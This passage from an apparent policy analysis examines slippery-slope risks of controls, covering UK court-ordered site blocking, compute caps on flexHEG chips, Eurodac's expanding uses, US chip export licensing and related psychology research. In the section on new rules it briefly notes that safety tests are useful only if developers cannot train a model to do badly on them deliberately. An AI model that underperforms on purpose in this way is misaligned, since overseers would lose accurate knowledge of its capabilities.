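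The film industry picked BT because it was the largest provider and "already has the technology in place", according to an industry representative quoted by the legal scholar McIntyre (2011) the day after the July ruling. That technology, Cleanfeed, had already been shown to work. McIntyre also argues that having it weakened BT's legal position. A provider without a filter might have argued that the law gave no clear basis for imposing one, or that it couldn't tell what the court wanted it to do. BT did argue that the order was not "prescribed by law", as human rights law requires of limits on free expression, but the court disagreed, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

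Another provider, Sky, was blocking the same site by December 2011. *Sky blocks Newzbin, important legal and technical questions need answering* pointed out that Arnold had not ruled out making the applicants pay in another case, and argued that Sky should have asked for its costs.

The question of who pays reached the Supreme Court through a dispute over counterfeit watches, jewellery and pens. In 2014 the companies behind Cartier, Montblanc and IWC obtained orders from Arnold against the five largest providers, which together served more than 90 per cent of the market. These were the first blocking orders to protect a trade mark. No statute provided for them specifically, so Arnold relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions, and the Court of Appeal agreed that he could. By 2018 only the costs were still in dispute. Sumption (2018), in *Cartier International AG and others v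 British Telecommunications Plc and another*, giving the Supreme Court's judgment, divided them into five:

1. buying and upgrading the blocking system;
2. managing it;
3. setting it up for a particular order;
4. updating the block as the sites move;
5. liabilities if the blocking goes wrong, for instance by cutting off a lawful site.

The providers did not complain about the first two costs, most of which they would have had to pay anyway to block child abuse images or offer parental controls. The court held that the trade mark owners must cover reasonable costs under the other three, because the providers were legally innocent and the orders served the owners' commercial interests.

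The ruling ended a practice under which rights-holders could ask for a block and leave the provider to pay for it. Charging the people who want the later step should slow a cost-lowering slope, but this charge was small. Sumption described the cost of complying with any one order as modest, and nobody had suggested that paying it would stop companies from enforcing their trade marks. Rights-holders still used the expensive part, the blocking system, for free. Making each new class of applicant contribute to the cost of that system would have slowed the slope more.

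Between the 2011 rulings and June 2018, courts granted copyright owners 17 more such injunctions against the providers in the appeal, or two to three a year. Sumption noted that the orders had become highly standardised and expected their use to increase. The number of orders understates the amount of blocking, because an order can cover further addresses that the rights-holder reports to the provider. The Cartier companies alone had found about 46,000 websites offering infringing goods. Still, each new order needed a court's approval, and all of them targeted infringements of existing rights.

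McIntyre thought function creep "inevitable" once Cleanfeed had shown that blocking could work. That probably overstates the filter's role, because Britain would very likely have blocked some pirate sites without it. EU directives required member states to make blocking injunctions available, and British regulations made in 2003 provided for injunctions against copyright infringement. Sumption thought that English courts could have made the Cartier order even without European law, under a power he traced to an 1871 case about a forwarding agent who had unwittingly handled counterfeit cigars. Courts in Austria and France have also dealt with blocking orders.

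But Cleanfeed probably affected when the court order came and which provider the studios sued first. It may also have affected the legal result, because European law required courts to avoid unnecessarily costly remedies. A judge would have found it harder to order a provider to spend a million pounds on a new filter than to order BT to add a site to an old one. By the counterfactual test, Cleanfeed raised the probability of the later step, but that probability was already high.

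### A cost ledger for four kinds of chip

The three compute cap designs differ in what a government would still have to build, sign or replace before it could take each of the four later steps, and verification-only hardware differs from all three. The table assumes that the operation counter and the operating licence run on flexHEG chips with updatable firmware, and that the verification-only hardware cannot stop a chip.

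| Design | Lower the cap | Cover more chips | Add a new kind of rule | Use it for a new purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnect limit, fixed pod | New, smaller pods, and years of waiting for old ones to go out of use | The limit built into more chip models | New silicon | Little to work with, since nobody can change the chips after sale |
| Interconnect limit, adjustable | A signed instruction | The hardware built into more chip models | Signed firmware if the chip can run the rule, otherwise new silicon | A signed instruction aimed at particular owners, if the design permits it |
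| Operation counter | A signed change to one number | The hardware built into more chip models | Signed firmware, and software that can check the rule | A signed update that treats some owners differently |
| Operating licence | Smaller allowances in the next licences | New hardware, or new firmware on some existing chips | New conditions for getting a licence | A signature withheld |
| Verification-only | A new law, with no change to the chip | The hardware built into more chip models | A new law and new software for proof; other hardware or firmware to block anything | A legal order to hand over records |

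The difference is largest for lowering the cap. On an updatable counter, the threshold can be a number in a settings file, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing that number within a preset range might need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. Owners would have a reason not to install a stricter cap, but flexHEG firmware expires, so if updates are due every three months, every working chip will have the new cap in about three months.

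With fixed pods, the government has to wait for new hardware to tighten the limit. A manufacturer that already makes pods could perhaps shrink them without redesigning the chip, which would save much of the design time. But the old chips would still matter at the frontier for three or four years, and probably longer, since a stricter limit on new pods would give owners a reason to keep the old ones. Ansari cites a similar estimate of about four years for new on-chip mechanisms to spread widely enough. A new government could easily take office, or the current one change its mind, before the stricter limit took full effect.

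However, an interconnect limit can be easy to change. Petrie and Aarne describe a version for flexHEG in which each guarantee processor must request permission from an outside authority, before a job starts, to send data to a list of other chips. The authority can attach limits on bandwidth or time. Such a limit would be as easy to tighten as a counter, and in practice it would work much like a licence. In their decentralised alternative, each processor looks up the other chips' keys in its own table and needs no outside permission. A legislator told that a bill would "only" limit the size of clusters should find out which of these designs the engineers have in mind.

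### Wider coverage, new rules and new purposes

Covering more chips is expensive under almost every design, because a signed update can't add hardware that a chip lacks. The first cap would reduce the engineering cost somewhat. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and they want it to be reusable in other hardware, so a government that later wanted to cap consumer graphics chips would not have to start from scratch. Millions of older consumer chips would still be outside the system. The exception is a chip that contains the hardware but is legally exempt. If manufacturers found it simplest to put the same parts in every model, the uncapped chips would be exempt only by law, and a signed update could extend the cap to all of them.

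New kinds of rules vary in cost, and location limits would be among the cheapest. Chips can estimate where they are by timing signals to and from trusted servers, and Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Rules about how a developer trains a model need more research. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 20 person-years for a system that records and checks what the chips compute, four more for simple tests such as counting linked chips, and at least ten for harder tests, such as detecting reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A government could afford all of this, but money might not be enough. For example, a compulsory safety test is only useful if developers can't train a model to do badly on it deliberately, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

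Using the system for a new purpose is easiest under an operating licence, because nobody has to write software or sign an update. The authority need only be slow to sign the next licence. With a counter that applies one threshold to everybody, a government that wanted to punish a single company would have to persuade the approvers to accept a rule that singled it out. Petrie and colleagues write that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the chips, but they think that general rules make it hard to use that power against a particular company.

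Verification-only hardware resembles the gun register because it only provides information. It could record how much computing went into a model, what data the developer used and which machines later received the model. A government could demand more of these records by changing the law, but to stop a training run it would have to order the operator to do so or have new equipment installed in the data centre.

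How much new equipment a later control needed would depend on where the verifying processor sits. If all data entering the chip passes through the processor, as on a flexHEG device, new firmware might be enough. A device off to one side that only measures power use or reads memory can't block anything. The enclosure might also need work before it could disable a chip. One option is to add capacitors that would destroy the chip with a voltage surge if someone opened the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could add these to existing designs fairly simply, but that fuses inside the chip have to be part of the original design.

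Firmware licensing doesn't need the missing hardware and might work on some existing chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the authority could renew licences only for owners whose records show that they have followed the rules. Licensing would then let the authority use a verification system to stop chips, which that system could never do by itself. This would be less secure than a purpose-built cap, but large companies that wanted to obey the law would probably comply.

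Some of the saving will come even if no legislature passes a cap. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic over its fast links, and that engineers could adapt them to enforce a limit set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter computing but also the easiest to cheat, because the counters are there for debugging and the firmware gives access to them. To the extent that chipmakers have already paid for these parts, the cap itself does less to lower the cost of the next control.

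Designers could try to make an updatable chip expensive to convert, like Volokh's special cameras, by fixing some rules in firmware that nobody can change. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this is feasible in early versions. Designers would need a precise language for stating what future updates may not do, and the permanent firmware would have to be right the first time.

Limits on updatable chips are also easier to relax. If a cap of 10^26 FLOP proved too strict, the approvers could raise it with an update, while the owners of fixed pods would have to buy new ones. This is a good reason to prefer updates if the main worry is an honest mistake. Easy reversal wouldn't help the moderates in the camera example, because by the end 60 per cent of the voters want to keep face recognition.

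### When a lower price changes little

The cost-lowering slope applies only if the cost that the first control reduces was what stood in the way of the next one. In the camera example, the only cost is the money spent on the cameras. The main loss from a stricter compute cap is the training that companies could no longer do. A signed update makes the cap easy to impose but doesn't reduce that loss, so the companies, their customers and their investors would have as much reason as before to fight it. Critics are right that a government could technically lower the cap with a few signatures, but this would have a large effect on the vote only if many people had opposed a lower cap because it was too hard to enforce.

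Political opposition is a weaker safeguard when the later control harms only a few. If an authority delays one company's licence, most voters lose nothing they would notice, and the company's competitors may gain. The expense of enforcement is then a larger part of what holds the authority back, so a system that makes enforcement nearly free removes more of the restraint. Defenders of a compute cap who rely on the political difficulty of lowering the threshold for everybody have not addressed controls aimed at a few companies.

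Existing hardware controls also don't make it easier to enforce a rule that the hardware cannot apply, such as one that depends on the user's intent. Suppose a government wanted to ban companies from training models for political propaganda. If measurements on the chip could not distinguish this training from training for advertising, an operation counter would not help the government enforce the ban.

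An operating licence could make it easier for a government to control what developers train, because the official who grants the licence can judge a developer's intentions from audits, informants or newspaper reports. A government that suspected a company of training propaganda models could stop the company's large training runs by refusing to renew its licence, even if the suspicion was wrong.

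## When money already spent invites new uses

The city's street cameras made face recognition cheaper without changing what anybody wanted. But past spending can also change people's preferences, or create organisations whose income depends on the system growing. The next control may then gain support even if it is no cheaper.

In Volokh's account of the camera vote, some residents reason that once the city has paid for cameras it "might as well get the most bang for the buck". A voter who always liked face recognition but thought the cameras too expensive could say this, since voting no would no longer save the money. So could a voter who has doubts about face recognition but drops them because leaving the cameras half used would feel like a waste. The second voter commits the sunk-cost fallacy by treating money that nobody can recover as a reason to go further. In a 1985 experiment by the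 psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, theatre-goers who had paid full price for season tickets went to more of the early plays than those randomly given a discount.

If a manufacturer had donated the cameras, the first voter would still vote for face recognition, but the second would have no spending to justify and would probably vote against it.

The second kind of voter matters most when a lower price is not enough. If 45 per cent of voters want face recognition in principle and 35 per cent want only plain cameras, the software loses however cheap it gets. But if one in five of the plain-camera voters switches to avoid wasting the cameras, the software wins by 52 to 48. Volokh also considers a system in which any change needs 55 per cent, to allow for a second chamber, an executive's signature and a general bias towards the status quo. Two in seven would then have to switch.

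It also matters whether removing the control would save money. In Volokh's example, most voters prefer plain cameras to no cameras, and then prefer face recognition to plain cameras. Yet 58 per cent would rather have no cameras than face recognition, if removing the cameras saves their cost. A city that rented its cameras by the month could therefore move from no cameras to plain cameras to face recognition and back to none. A city that bought them would stop at face recognition, because taking them down recovers nothing. A control that is expensive to build and cheap to run is more exposed to this slope than one with large running costs, which give people a reason to object every year.

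### Eurodac

Under the Dublin Convention of 1990, one member state is responsible for each asylum application in the European Union. Eurodac, a central fingerprint database, helps officials work out which state. *Council Regulation (EC) No 2725/2000* (Council of the European Union, 2000) created it for that purpose alone and called on member states to penalise any other use. The database has been in use since 2003, according to The Register (2012).

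In November 2005, less than three years after Eurodac started, the European Commission suggested letting security authorities search it in well-defined cases. The Commission formally proposed police access in September 2009. A month later, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who advises EU institutions on privacy, expressed "serious doubts" about whether the plan was legitimate or necessary (EDPS, *Law enforcement access to EURODAC*, 2009). Those proposals did not become law. In 2012 the Commission proposed police access again, this time within a single new Eurodac regulation. The regulation was part of an asylum package that the Commission hoped to complete by the end of the year.

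The *Opinion of the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2012) found the evidence for police access neither sufficient nor up to date. Peter Hustinx, the Supervisor at the time, objected to using data for another purpose "just because the data has already been collected". The European Parliament's civil liberties committee approved the plan in December 2012. The Greens opposed it, as did the UN refugee agency, according to Greens/EFA's *EU asylum fingerprint database and police access* (2012). *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) then gave national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, access to the data for investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. The regulation replaced the original rules in July 2015.

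The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) goes much further, listing ten purposes that include controlling irregular immigration, protecting children, supporting two other border databases and producing statistics. Most of it has applied since 12 June 2026, the date EU Law Analysis (2024) gave when the text was new.

| | 2000 regulation | 2013 regulation | 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
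| Main purpose | Deciding which state handles an asylum claim | The same, plus police access | Ten purposes, including migration control |
| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Biometric data | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints and facial images |
| People found staying illegally | Checked against the database, then erased | Checked, not stored | Stored for five years |
| Police searches | None | By fingerprint, for serious crimes | Also by facial image or personal details, with simpler access |

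Migration politics explains much of the last column. In October 2015, EU governments endorsed using Eurodac to return people to their home countries. More than a million people reached Europe by sea that year. Fingerprinting six-year-olds, photographing faces and scanning passports all require new work and money, despite the earlier investment. Governments that wanted to deport more people would have wanted such records even without Eurodac, and might have built a database to hold them.

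Police access is harder to explain that way, since the Commission raised it ten years before the arrivals of 2015. The police also had their own national fingerprint databases, and a 2008 EU decision provided for searches across borders. Without Eurodac, someone would have had to propose collecting asylum seekers' fingerprints for the police and explain why they should be singled out. Hustinx complained that the Commission had failed to explain this even though the database already existed. The police probably wanted more fingerprints because of concern about terrorism, and got those of asylum seekers because Eurodac already held them.

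Much of this is the same cheap-information effect as with the gun register, but there is also some sign of the "bang for the buck" attitude. The recitals of the 2024 regulation, which set out its reasons, encourage member states to reuse biometric data they have already taken. They acknowledge that Eurodac's original purpose did not require matching prints from crime scenes, but describe the feature as very valuable for the police. They also express the hope that broader access will let governments "use all existing tools". Officials can write such phrases about almost any measure, so this is weak evidence that past spending changed anybody's mind.

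The first formal proposal for police access to Eurodac came three years before eu-LISA, which runs Eurodac and other large EU databases, took up its duties in December 2012. So the agency did not start the expansion of Eurodac's use to give itself work, though it has since gained work from the expansion. The 2024 regulation requires it to produce statistics that combine data from Eurodac and three other systems.

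In one case, an earlier investment kept people out of Eurodac. The 2024 regulation extends Eurodac to people who receive temporary protection during a mass influx, starting in 2029. It exempts those who fled the war in Ukraine because the Commission had already set up a separate platform to exchange information about them. Money already spent on one system encourages people to use it, which can remove the reason to extend another.

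### A security licence that earns money

US export licensing for advanced AI chips began as a security measure. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license two chips for sale in China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. (Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within an earlier performance limit.)

Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. A payment required to get a licence looks very much like a fee, though the government can argue that the companies agreed to pay it.

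In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. The following month the administration revised its licensing policy and imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on certain advanced chips. The tariff would apply to chips passing through the United States on their way from factories in Taiwan to China. On its face, an import tariff avoids the ban on export taxes. In February 2026, GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) noted that H200 sales to Chinese state-owned enterprises and military users were still barred, and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained completely embargoed.

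By the counterfactual test, the licensing system mattered a great deal, and more clearly than Eurodac did for the police. Without a licence requirement, the government would have had no permission to sell, and it could not simply have taxed the exports. But the licensing system did not create the government's wish for such deals. In the same month as the 15 per cent agreement, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel.

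At 25 per cent, the government collects $250 million on $1 billion of sales, but only if it approves them, so the revenue gives officials a reason to avoid a stricter ban. But it also gives them a reason to keep the licence requirement after the security argument for it has weakened, and to extend it to other products that companies badly want to sell.

Suppose an authority charged a fee for each operating licence for a large training run. With the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, few developers would need a licence. At 10^24, many more would, and the authority's income would rise as long as it approved most of them. Such an authority would gain more from a low threshold and generous approvals than from prohibition, so the slide may be towards wider licensing rather than the ban some critics imagine. A university that had to buy permission for work it once did freely would still be right to count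 this as a harmful later step.

### Companies that sell the checking

The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, has support from companies that sell such checks. In February 2026 GeoComply, whose location software runs on more than 200 million devices, published a paper with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, urging Congress to pass the bill. Six technology-tracking firms jointly endorsed the bill in June 2026 (OECD, *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China*, 2026).

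Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, months before either document, so these firms did not start the campaign, at least not in public. Groups with nothing to sell also support the bill. Semafor reports that American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action asked House leaders to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill.

Much larger companies oppose the bill. ITI (2025), a letter from the technology industry, warned that Chinese chipmakers could advertise their products as "tracking-free" and take sales from American ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, also opposed the bill, Newsroom America reports. As long as tracking is optional, the firms that would profit from a mandate are much smaller than those that would bear its cost.

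A mandate could change that balance. The tracking firms would have steady income to defend, and chipmakers that had already redesigned their products would have less to lose from the next requirement. A chipmaker might want the rule extended so that competitors had to pay for the same features. Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment to the defence bill that would have the government "develop incentives" for the whole industry to adopt chip security mechanisms. Such incentives would weaken chipmakers' opposition, which now limits the tracking firms' influence.

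GeoComply's paper also suggests which later steps such a supplier would favour. It argues that export controls won't work without verification, but takes no position on how wide they should be. It predicts that if Chinese laboratories make advances on American chips, Congress will want stronger controls and the need for location checks will grow. A company paid to check chips gains when a rule covers more of them, but gains nothing directly from a lower cap on the chips it already checks. Supplier lobbying is therefore a better reason to expect wider coverage than a stricter threshold.

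### Who would pay for a compute cap

When a city buys cameras, every taxpayer can feel entitled to some return on them. But chip makers and buyers would bear most of the cost of a compute cap. Voters who learned that the hardware could enforce more rules than it currently does would not have paid for that unused capacity, at least not visibly, so they would have little reason to see it as waste.

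Companies that have already bought chips have a reason to oppose a stricter cap. At roughly $30,000 each, 100,000 H100 chips cost about $3 billion. At full speed they would reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP in twelve days, and a cap of 10^25 in little more than one. A company that wants a return on $3 billion will fight the lower cap, and it will fight harder if its managers are swayed by sunk costs. It could use the chips to run finished models instead of training new ones, so it would lose less than the purchase price suggests. Such a company would like the control hardware to give its own models more protection, or to make it easier to prove that it obeys the law.

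The mechanism is stronger in the public bodies that a cap would need. A chip registry, an office that guards the signing keys and a licensing authority all need enough staff for an emergency, so they have spare capacity on most days. Suppose a licensing authority costs $50 million a year and only 20 training runs a year exceed the threshold. Each licence then costs $2.5 million to issue, which a budget committee may find absurd. If the same staff could handle 500 runs under a lower threshold, each licence would cost $100,000. The authority could then recommend the lower threshold as a saving, even if nobody had shown that the additional runs are dangerous.

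These figures are invented, and no such authority exists to test them on. But the designs clearly differ in how many people they would keep employed. Fixed pods need almost no staff once sold. An operation counter applies its threshold automatically, but someone must still prepare and sign its firmware updates. An operating licence needs a permanent office, and verification-only hardware is of little use without auditors and record-keepers.

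Legislators could weaken the incentive without giving up much. They could fund the authority with a fixed budget instead of fees, and staff it with people on loan from other regulators, who could return to their old jobs if there was little work. They could also have a different body recommend thresholds. The incentive is harder to weaken for verification companies. A public agency could do the checking instead, but it might then look for more things to check.

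### FlexHEG's planned path

Petrie and colleagues openly sketch a plan to extend an installed base of flexHEG hardware, moving from good practice to legal requirement to international regime. In the first, modest installations, a custom network card might act as the guarantee processor for a server or a small group of servers, with locks, tamper-evident seals and security cameras in place of a proper enclosure.

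Petrie and colleagues recommend policies that "create a demand for the technology", such as writing hardware security into export controls, data centre standards and government purchasing. Following this advice would also create companies with an interest in the next stage.

The plan relied on a US export framework of January 2025, which would have required strict security at certain data centres in a middle tier of countries. Petrie and colleagues expected much of the early hardware to go there, but the government abandoned the framework that May. Hardware may never be widely installed if its adoption depends on one administration's rules.

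If it does, it would also be the starting point for an international agreement. Petrie and colleagues admit that these early systems would not be entirely trustworthy, because no outsider would have supervised their manufacture. They expect states to rely on them for a time "in the absence of better options". States would then use the hardware because it already existed, much as the police used Eurodac.

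Later, an internationally approved design would replace the first one, and an international body would probably keep a register of all powerful AI chips. The original hardware would be largely written off, but the experience, standards and trust gained in the first stage would remain. Sunk-cost reasoning could obstruct this plan, because governments that had paid to spread the temporary system might refuse to pay for its replacement, leaving the world with the less trustworthy version.

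Petrie and colleagues also want research to begin before anyone knows whether states will need such an agreement, because they think the work is likely to prove valuable "in one way or another". One of the other uses they list for less secure versions is domestic regulation. Having other uses makes the research a safer investment, but it also means that if the treaty never came, the people who had built the hardware could propose a domestic use for it. Rules for that use would not need the consent of several rival states, and that consent is the main protection against abuse that Petrie and colleagues offer.

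## When an accepted limit makes a stricter one look small

People who have lived under a limit for some years may find a stricter one less extreme than they once did, even if the first limit cost them nothing and did not make the stricter one cheaper to enforce. A legislator may vote for a cap of 10^26 FLOP partly because her colleagues think a cap of 10^24 is absurd, then find a few years later that they think 10^24 is merely strict. Volokh describes three ways this could happen. People may infer from a law's existence that it is right. They may favour the middle option, so their preference shifts when the range of options shifts. Or they may ignore each change because it is small.

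### Learning from the law

In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed the police to record the numbers a person dials without a warrant. In 2001 Congress debated whether the government could track the email addresses people write to and the web pages they visit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* points out that both sides argued over how closely the new tracking resembled the old, and few people asked whether the old tracking was right.

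Some of them may have confused what is legal with what is proper. But Volokh thinks it can be reasonable to infer what is proper from what is legal. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may conclude that it is dangerous because Congress banned it, presumably after consulting experts. He calls this the is-ought heuristic. Since people use it to fill a gap in their knowledge, he expects it to matter most when they have no strong views, don't reason from a firm ideology, trust the legal system, and find the subject complicated. He offers these conditions as plausible conjectures, not proven findings.

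A compute cap meets at least two of the conditions, because the subject is technical and few voters have an opinion about a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A voter who hears that chips must block larger training runs may conclude that experts have found those runs dangerous, and so become more willing to believe that somewhat smaller runs are dangerous too. If she thinks the biggest AI companies wanted the cap to keep out competitors, she will probably treat it as weaker evidence of danger.

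But a law that forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP also permits runs below it. A voter who trusts Congress has as much reason to think the smaller runs are safe as to think the larger ones are dangerous. The cap makes a stricter one more acceptable only if people remember the principle that large runs can be dangerous but forget the threshold Congress chose.

### Favouring the middle

Before any cap exists, the options under discussion might be no cap, a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which makes 10^24 the extreme choice. Once the 10^26 cap is in force, people may stop discussing the option of no cap, and someone may propose 10^22, which would make 10^24 the middle option.

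The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …* supports this with a 1992 experiment on cameras by the psychologists Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky. When 106 people chose between a cheap model and a mid-priced one, they split evenly. Another 115 people could also choose an expensive model. Of these, 57 per cent took the mid-priced camera and 22 per cent the cheap one, so the mid-priced camera's share of the choices between those two rose from 50 to 72 per cent. Other researchers have found the same compromise effect in mock juries and in many studies of shoppers, though its size varies.

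For a cap, the effect depends on which options are still under debate. In the United States, having no threshold is still one of them. President Trump revoked the order requiring reports of training runs above 10^26 FLOP less than 15 months after President Biden issued it. If the live proposals are repeal, the present cap and a stricter cap, the present cap is the compromise, and a preference for the middle option helps keep it in place.

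### Changes too small to argue about

Volokh's example of a small change is a ban on .50-caliber rifles. Few people own one, and nobody claims the ban alone would have much effect on gun rights or gun crime. Most voters will not study the question and may follow politicians or newspapers they generally trust. Reporters would rather cover something new than the sixth or seventh step in a series. Legislators with a budget to pass may defer to colleagues or trade their votes for something they care about more. Opponents may keep quiet to avoid looking like extremists. If people evade the first law, its supporters can present the next one as closing a loophole.

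Some campaigners rely on this. Barbara Fass, a mayor of Stockton, California, who supported a ban on assault rifles, told ABC News, "I think you have to do it a step at a time."

Volokh notes that voters who defer to others on small questions may defer to opponents of a change as easily as to its supporters. Inattention favours whichever small changes have the backing of trusted institutions or of an intensely committed minority. With a compute cap, people who fear AI and companies that want to train larger models could both be such minorities. Public inattention could therefore make it as easy to loosen a cap in small steps as to tighten it.

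### What the experiments measured

Little research directly tests whether an accepted limit makes a stricter one look small. Anderson (2025), in *And the next thing you know ideological differences in slippery slope thinking*, finds only a few lines of empirical work on the psychology of slippery slope thinking. The most relevant line began with *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006), which tested whether accepting one case into a category leads people to extend the category to similar cases.

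In one experiment, students learned that areas of Finland could win protected status if they had an "unusually high number" of large animal species. The government had refused areas with 114 and 149 species and accepted areas with 224 and 259. One group of 15 learned that it had also accepted an area with 194, and another group of 15 learned that it had accepted one with 218. Each student then decided whether to accept an area with 179. In the first group 11 of the 15 accepted it, and in the second group none did.

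Thirty other students rated a slippery slope argument that used the same numbers and claimed that accepting the first area would lead to accepting the one with 179 species. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating was 4.0 when the first area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. This difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation is fairly large, but the groups were small and even the stronger argument did not convince most of the students.

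Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, reported further experiments with the same pattern. People found arguments stronger when the two ends of the slope were similar, and their confidence in their own classifications predicted how strong they found the argument. Because the same team ran these extensions, they are weaker support than an independent replication.

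The students were also behaving sensibly. An area with 179 species is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218, so anyone who matched it to the nearest known case would have answered as they did. They needed some such method because nobody had told them where the line was, whereas a cap of 10^26 FLOP sets an explicit one. The experiment is therefore a better model for vague terms, such as "chips that matter for AI", than for a numerical cap.

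Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied what happens when the things people are looking for become rare. In the first of seven studies, 21 Harvard students judged whether 1,000 dots, ranging in colour from purple to blue, were blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 per cent. Unlike the students whose mix stayed the same, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

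The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent. The effect reversed when blue dots became more common. It also appeared when 48 students looked for threatening faces, and when 84 students acted as an ethics board reviewing 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

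The samples ranged from 21 to 91 people, all Harvard students. Levari and colleagues report the effect as regression coefficients, which are hard to convert into a simple measure of its size. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports a shift of 0.6 standard deviations in a pilot, followed by a preregistered online repeat of the dot experiment with 51 usable participants. The category widened again, but only when participants did not learn whether their answers were right. When they got feedback after each dot, they called fewer ambiguous dots blue as blue became rare. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that the widening disappeared for people who had done the version with feedback first.

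Since Levari took part in both studies, the second is not a fully independent replication. FORRT, a site where researchers nominate studies for replication, lists the original, and a March 2026 comment there reports reproducing the first study. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor cite later work that found the widening in judgments of women's body size but not of men's. They conclude that it is still unclear whether the effect is a general feature of judgment or depends on what is being judged.

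Chips can count the operations in a training run, so officials who only check whether a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP have little room to apply the cap to more runs. Officials who decide what the number should be, or which runs below it look dangerous, don't get that kind of feedback, because they never find out whether a model they blocked would have done harm. A licensing office that has stopped all the largest runs might come to see the next largest as alarming, and nothing would happen to correct that view.

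### The public as a thermostat

Research on public opinion suggests that expanding a policy can also reduce demand for more of it. Political scientist Christopher Wlezien's 1995 article *The Public as Thermostat* compared US government spending with surveys asking whether it was too low, too high or about right. When defence spending rose, fewer people wanted more of it, and a group of five social programmes showed a similar pattern. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien later found the same in Britain and Canada, more strongly on issues the public pays attention to.

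In Wlezien's model, people have a preferred level of a policy and compare it with what they are getting:

demand for more = preferred level − actual level

If a cap works this way, adopting it satisfies part of the demand for limits, so a stricter cap should get less support than before, which is the opposite of what a slippery slope argument predicts. But the finding doesn't show that policy has no effect on people's preferences. Suppose each unit of extra strictness raises the preferred strictness by b units. Demand for more strictness (preferred minus actual) then changes by b − 1, so it falls whenever b is less than 1, even if b is well above zero.

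If governments keep adjusting policy to match what people want, an initial gap of g leads to a total tightening of g + bg + b²g + ..., or g/(1 − b). Say the cap is 10^27, the public prefers 10^26 (a gap of one order of magnitude), and b is 0.5. When the government lowers the cap tenfold, people want it a little lower still, and after repeated adjustments the cap settles at 10^25. A legislator who wanted 10^26 would have reason to complain, even though demand for further limits fell in every survey along the way.

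Nobody has measured b for limits on computing. On some subjects, opinion doesn't behave like a thermostat. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021), by Mary Layton Atkinson and colleagues, found that American views on equality for women, black people and gay people moved in a liberal direction for decades, whichever party governed. A cap looks more like ordinary regulation, where the thermostat usually works, but that might change if people came to see the cap as a moral question. The thermostat also depends on voters noticing policy changes, so it offers less protection against small or technical ones.

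### Export limits on computers and chips

Governments have set numerical limits on computing for decades. In the 1990s the United States controlled computer exports by performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1994 it raised the level at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From 1996, companies could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without an individual licence. The government announced increases in that limit to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002.

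The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Ordinary business computers kept exceeding it, buyers could link several small machines together, and American manufacturers complained of losing sales. The rules tightened only once, in 1997, when Congress required companies to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries concerned, after American computers had turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

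The limits on AI chips have moved both ways. The October 2022 rule restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a performance score of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with chips with slower links. In October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed condition and added performance limits as low as 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area. It restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, issued a worldwide licensing framework in January 2025, and required licences for Nvidia's H20 that April.

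The US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework in May 2025 and agreed in August to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In January 2026 it stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold, although exporters still needed a licence for them.

| Limits | Times tightened | Times loosened | Main causes |
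|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on computer exports, 1994 to January 2002 | 1 | 7 | Faster ordinary computers and lost sales; the tightening followed a scandal |
| US limits on AI chip exports, after October 2022 and up to January 2026 | 4 | 3 | Chips designed to fit the rules and worries about China's progress, then a new administration's trade policy |
| Training-compute thresholds in AI law, 2023 to 2026 | 0 | 1 | A new president revoked the US reporting order |

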